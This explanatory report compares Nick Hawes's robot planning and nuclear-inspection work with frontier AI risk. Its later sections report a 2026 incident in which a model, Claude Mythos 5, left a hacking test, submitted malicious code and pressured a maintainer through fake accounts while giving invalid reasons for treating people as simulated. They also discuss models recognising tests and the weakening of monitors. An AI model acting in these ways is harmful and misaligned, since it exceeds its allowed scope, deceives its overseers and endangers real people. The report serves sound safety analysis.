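Suppose it thinks the person is 80% likely to be alert. Their chance of a good photograph is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which beats the autopilot. If the photograph turns out badly, Bayes' rule gives:

P(alert | bad photo) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The person's chance of success on the next attempt falls to about 0.52, and the autopilot becomes the better choice. The full method also looks further ahead and accounts for the person getting tired while flying. If the person has a 50% chance of being tired after n tasks, their probability of staying alert through any one task is (1/2)^(1/n).

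Over 2,000 simulated flights, this method used less fuel than one that assumed people tire after a fixed number of steps. The difference was less than 5% when both methods had the right fatigue rate. The gap was much larger when people tired sooner than the model predicted, because the simpler method kept giving the drone to an exhausted pilot. The team also tested the method on the computer game Angry Birds, with a "human" player of unknown skill. It hit more targets than a method that assumed average skill, except when the player's skill was already nearly certain.

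The human player was one of two computer programs, one that played well and one that played badly, and the drone pilot was also simulated. In the model, control also passes instantly and without penalty, but a real person who has been doing something else needs time to understand what the robot is doing. That delay matters most in an emergency. So these results support tracking an operator's performance, but they don't show that a handover would be safe.

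When one operator oversees many robots, several may need help at once. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), the robots bid for the operator's help. Each bid is the calculated improvement in that robot's performance with help, plus a bonus for what the robots would learn about the operator's skill, and the highest bidder gets the help. In simulations with four robots, this cut the average penalty per robot from about 200 to 132, compared with a method that treated the operator's skill as already known. Planning for all the robots together took about 10 minutes per decision with two robots and 193 minutes with three. Bidding took two minutes, which the team thinks faster code could shorten. At that speed, it only suits robots that can wait safely.

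### Removing people from danger

The strongest reason to accept less supervision of a robot is that close supervision would put a person in danger. In his undated slides *Robotic Inspection for the Nuclear Industry*, Hawes begins the case for robots with ALARP, the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If a robot can take a radiation reading at a reasonable price, sending a person is harder to justify.

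According to the slides, Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has 2,200 buildings, and its clean-up will cost an estimated £67 billion and take more than a century. The slides also describe three robots already used there. CARMA, which looks for alpha contamination on floors, became the first fully autonomous robot on the site and was working in an active area in May 2019. MIRRAX can enter through a port 120 mm wide and made a 3D image of a reprocessing plant. AVEXIS was the first robot inside the Magnox waste silos, where such deployments are now routine. All three came from partners, chiefly the University of Manchester, in RAIN, a research hub for robotics and AI in the nuclear industry that, according to the IET, aims to reduce risk and promote remote inspection. Their use shows that a cautious industry will admit robots, but it is not evidence for the planning methods of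 Hawes's group.

ALARP covers the risks that a robot creates as well as those it removes. Hawes's list of challenges includes retrieving robots, since an abandoned one becomes more nuclear waste, communicating with them while they run, and choosing between teleoperation, a human-in-the-loop and autonomy. At JET, the timetable called for 70 rounds in 35 days. If people would otherwise have done every round on foot, and all six serious or fatal interventions had required somebody to enter the hall, the robot would have cut the number of visits from 70 to six. This rough comparison strongly favours the robot, but it considers only exposure to radiation.

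A site that replaces an inspector with a robot loses a person who might notice something that isn't on the list, such as a smell or a drip. A robot can also miss things that are on the list. At B1, 57 of the robot's 730 inspection actions failed, or about 8%. Hawes told the London audience that people get bored, point the camera at the wrong place or forget to take the picture, and that a robot gives "a bit more reliability". That is plausible for repetitive work such as photographing the same gauge many times, but the trials did not measure how often human inspectors fail. People can also stay in control without being in the room. Someone in an office can watch a robot through its cameras if the connection holds, so communications matter for safety as well as convenience.

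The last challenge on the slide is "confidence of site operators in robotics and AI". Trust here means whether the people responsible for a plant will rely on the robot when they could send a worker. They may underrate a good robot or overrate a bad one, so their confidence can't replace a measured failure rate. Policy@Manchester (2022) argues that software decisions must be transparent so users can check that hazards are as low as reasonably practicable. Six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the same issue at a workshop on autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) records the workshop's concerns, which included testing, explanations that users can understand and how robots and people work together.

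Regulators seem to be moving at about the pace Hawes expected. Slides from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describe a project to support a "responsible and gradual shift" from AI uses with low autonomy and little effect on safety towards uses with more autonomy and a greater effect on safety.

The robots are changing faster. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Boston Dynamics reports more than 1,500 Spots with customers, and its inspection software now uses a Google AI model to read gauges. In 2014 Hawes wanted a simulator realistic and fast enough to test days of deployment in hours. Google now reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model controlled a real Spot after practising in a simulated copy it had built itself. The next step would be a robot that acts on what it reads. After an abnormal reading, it might photograph the gauge again from another position, inspect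 the connected valve and report what it found. At present a person has to find the abnormal reading in the recordings, which is slow but is one of the remaining points at which somebody checks the robot's work.

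## How do his views compare with concerns about frontier AI models?

Hawes has said little in public about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the AI Summit London in June 2024, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "nonsense", according to Wodecki. AGI usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Wodecki quotes only that word, so Hawes may have meant that AGI will never exist, or that the idea is too vague to guide research. The second reading fits better with his essay for the University of Birmingham, where he called human-like intelligence in robots "a science fiction dream" that nobody could yet define well enough to work on.

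He was more positive about existing AI tools in the interview that Ali published in September 2025. He said they could automate more kinds of tasks than older software could, including searching long, unstructured documents and answering customers on a specific topic. He thought "perhaps the biggest con" was that people didn't know how to use AI very well, citing copyright as a legal issue they didn't really understand. One of his biggest concerns was AI's energy use, which he thought people tended to overlook. He also mentioned unpredictability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but said people were "getting good at dealing with" these by restricting what a model can produce.

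The sources reviewed for this report contain no remarks by Hawes on catastrophic risk or misalignment. The closest is a joke in a University of Birmingham podcast (2011). When the interviewer said it was reassuring that robots couldn't replace people just yet, Hawes replied that they might take over limited functions but were "not going to rule over us yet". SpeakOut, a speakers' agency, also lists a TEDx talk by him called "I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords". A joke and a title are too little to show what he thinks about either subject. The comparison with frontier AI is therefore an inference from his other remarks and his group's methods, and he might not accept it.

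### His remark about multi-step tasks

Hawes told Ali that AI systems were still "largely single-shot processes" and that not many could complete a series of separate tasks to reach a goal. His examples were booking a holiday and arranging a delivery, which both require coordinating several independent parts.

By late 2026, "single-shot" was no longer a good description of how frontier models work on a computer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report, that these models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. Wide use of these agents doesn't prove that they finish such tasks reliably.

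Hawes's best reply would be that mistakes in physical tasks are harder to undo than mistakes in digital ones. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a cup. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If a chore takes 50 movements and any mistake ruins it, the robot would finish the chore only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Even if 99.9% of its movements went as intended, it would fail about one chore in twenty.

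This reply is strong for now. Rachman and colleagues say that versatile AI robots "remain glitchy", that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones and that a strong wind can upset an advanced humanoid. But the calculation underestimates robots that can notice a mistake and recover. The reply may also not hold for long. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who three years ago would have said that robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime, but now expects this in five to ten years.

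### Where the danger comes from

Hawes sees the world's uncertainty as the main difficulty. When the University of Oxford asked him about the biggest opportunity or challenge in AI, he called for research on the variety of situations that robots will face and on algorithms that adapt to them. His group's robots follow policies that software computes from a written task. If a robot does something unwanted, an engineer can look for each possible cause: something unexpected happened, the model was wrong, the software had a bug or somebody wrote the wrong task.

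Nobody writes down a frontier model's aims in this way. The model learns its behaviour in training, and it may learn something its developers did not intend. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits people set for it.

The incident happened in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted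 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

One could try to describe this in Hawes's terms, as a robot that is wrong about where it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people. If that had been an honest mistake, the planning methods of Hawes's group would suggest a remedy. If a cautious planner estimated even a 5% chance that the maintainer was real, it would assign the plan a 5% chance of attacking a real person, and would reject it if the task specification prohibited ever doing so.

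But two findings don't fit an honest mistake. The model's justifications for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Better information about the world would not have fixed this, because the model could already give the right answer. Anthropic called its conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

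Hawes's warning against crediting AI tools with "identities" does not contradict these findings. AISI's definition of alignment concerns what a model does, and a tool can fail to act as intended whether or not it has an identity or wants anything. The warning is a reason to be careful with words such as "dishonesty", which can suggest a human motive that nobody has shown. His description of AI as "software and hardware tools" would mislead people only if they assumed that a model will stay within its task because it is a tool.

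### What counts as evidence

In the simulated office, Hawes's group calculated a 0.729 probability that the robot would finish its task. The figure depends on the model of the building, but anyone can check the calculation and see which door affects the probability most.

Frontier developers have nothing comparable for misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It supports this with four arguments, based on earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, the training of these models, and tests of their behavior. Each argument on its own supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

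Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two tests each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, both still miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

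The problem of a system behaving differently when it is tested hardly arises for Hawes's robots. When a robot records that a door was open on 18 of 20 visits, the counting doesn't affect the door or the robot. The sample may be small or old, but the counting hasn't biased it. With a frontier model, 1,000 tests without a bad action would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.3%. However, that figure applies only to situations the model can't distinguish from the tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not extend it to other situations.

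Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because the model in that case also reasoned that people were simulated when they were real.

Outside reviewers agree with Anthropic's overall conclusion but not with all of its reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment, or that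 its methods would necessarily detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

A robot like Spot is also safe largely because its abilities are limited. A robot dog with a gamma detector can fall over or block a corridor, but it can't do much else. This argument works well for Spot, whose abilities change only when somebody changes its hardware or software, but less well for frontier models, which developers are constantly making more capable. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, covers the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they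 had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

If tests before release can't settle the question, developers have to watch what models do in use. They often have a second language model check an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block harmful actions. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to catch harmful actions this way, and reported in December 2026 that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. By contrast, each long deployment gave Hawes's group more data about how robots fail.

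### One known site or open-ended use

According to Wodecki, Hawes said the robot at the JET fusion reactor had a script with six places to look at. His group could map the whole hall beforehand and list most of what the robot might do there. Nobody can make such a list for a frontier model, which may do tasks as different as writing software and negotiating by email.

Anthropic's risk report groups threats by whether people could reverse the harm and whether the model is used inside the company or by customers. According to the report, a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside Anthropic. A robotics company would probably expect the reverse, since its own engineers know the robot best and members of the public get in its way.

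Hawes's answer to unpredictable language models is to narrow their scope. He told Ali that many people were finding ways to focus these models on specific uses and keep their output within "reasonably predictable areas", and that "the real benefits" lay there. The July incident supports him. The task was narrow, but the model's internet connection gave it access to much more. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The bumper switch on the STRANDS robots worked on the same principle. The drawback is that a restricted model is less useful, and companies want agents because they can work across many programs and websites.

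### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want frontier systems to come with calculated guarantees much like those of Hawes's group. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
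- a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The office robot has all three: its world model is a Markov decision process, its specification is a temporal logic formula, and its verifier is a probabilistic model checker. The guarantee may also be a probability, as it is for the robot.

The approach is attractive for frontier AI because it doesn't require anyone to know a model's aims. If a model proposes a plan and the verifier shows the plan is safe, it matters much less whether the model recognised that it was being tested or gave a false reason. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for weaker versions of each part, such as a learned simulator in place of a hand-written world model.

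Researchers disagree about whether formal verification can work outside small, well-understood systems. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and gives no strong guarantee about the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model in enough detail. The difficulty grows quickly in robotics, where each extra door in the office model triples the number of combinations, so thirty doors have about 206 trillion. Good software does not examine every combination, but doors are far simpler than people. Specifying what to prove is just as hard, because nobody has a formula for "harm no one" that covers a care home, a software project and an election.

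Supporters can answer that AI will help build the models and write the proofs. AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier is now probably the easiest of the three parts. But better proofs do little to show that the world model is right, and if an untrusted AI wrote that model, people would need some other way to check it. As of December 2026, Taylor and colleagues write that developers still can't guarantee that frontier agents will always behave as intended. For now, guarantees of this kind are more realistic for a robot on a known site, or for one narrow part of a larger system.

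### Robots that run on foundation models

A robot controlled by a foundation model can slip on a wet floor like any other robot, and the model can also select an action that nobody intended.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes tests of popular language models in everyday situations, such as helping someone in a kitchen. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife. The researchers want independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine, and say that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the results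 may not describe current ones, but the case for a second system doesn't depend on the exact failure rate.

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests solves only part of this problem. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises a paper in *Science Robotics* by Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues. They argue that a chatbot can usually treat a request such as one for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in any context, while a robot has to judge the situation. Pappas's example is that it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Robey adds that robots could once simply shut down at preset limits, because engineers could foresee most of the risks.

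Robey and colleagues propose three kinds of protection: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that teaches the model which actions are safe in which situations. The rules and the training both rely on the model to act on what it has learned. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it could say that an attack would harm people, so rules and training are probably not enough on their own. A check outside the model doesn't have this weakness, and the methods of Hawes's group could contribute most there.

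Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoids in a care home in 2036 that predict the outcomes of several plans and choose the safest. Suppose one of them makes tea, and a separate program stops it from pouring whenever a camera detects a hand near the mug. If a hand is there in 5% of pours and the camera misses 2% of hands, the robot will pour hot water on somebody about once in 1,000 pours, or about once every 20 days at 50 pours a day. The care home could see from this figure that it needs a better camera or cooler tea, even if the foundation model works perfectly. The figure holds only if the robot can't pour without the program's permission, so the program has to run where the foundation model can't change it or switch it off.
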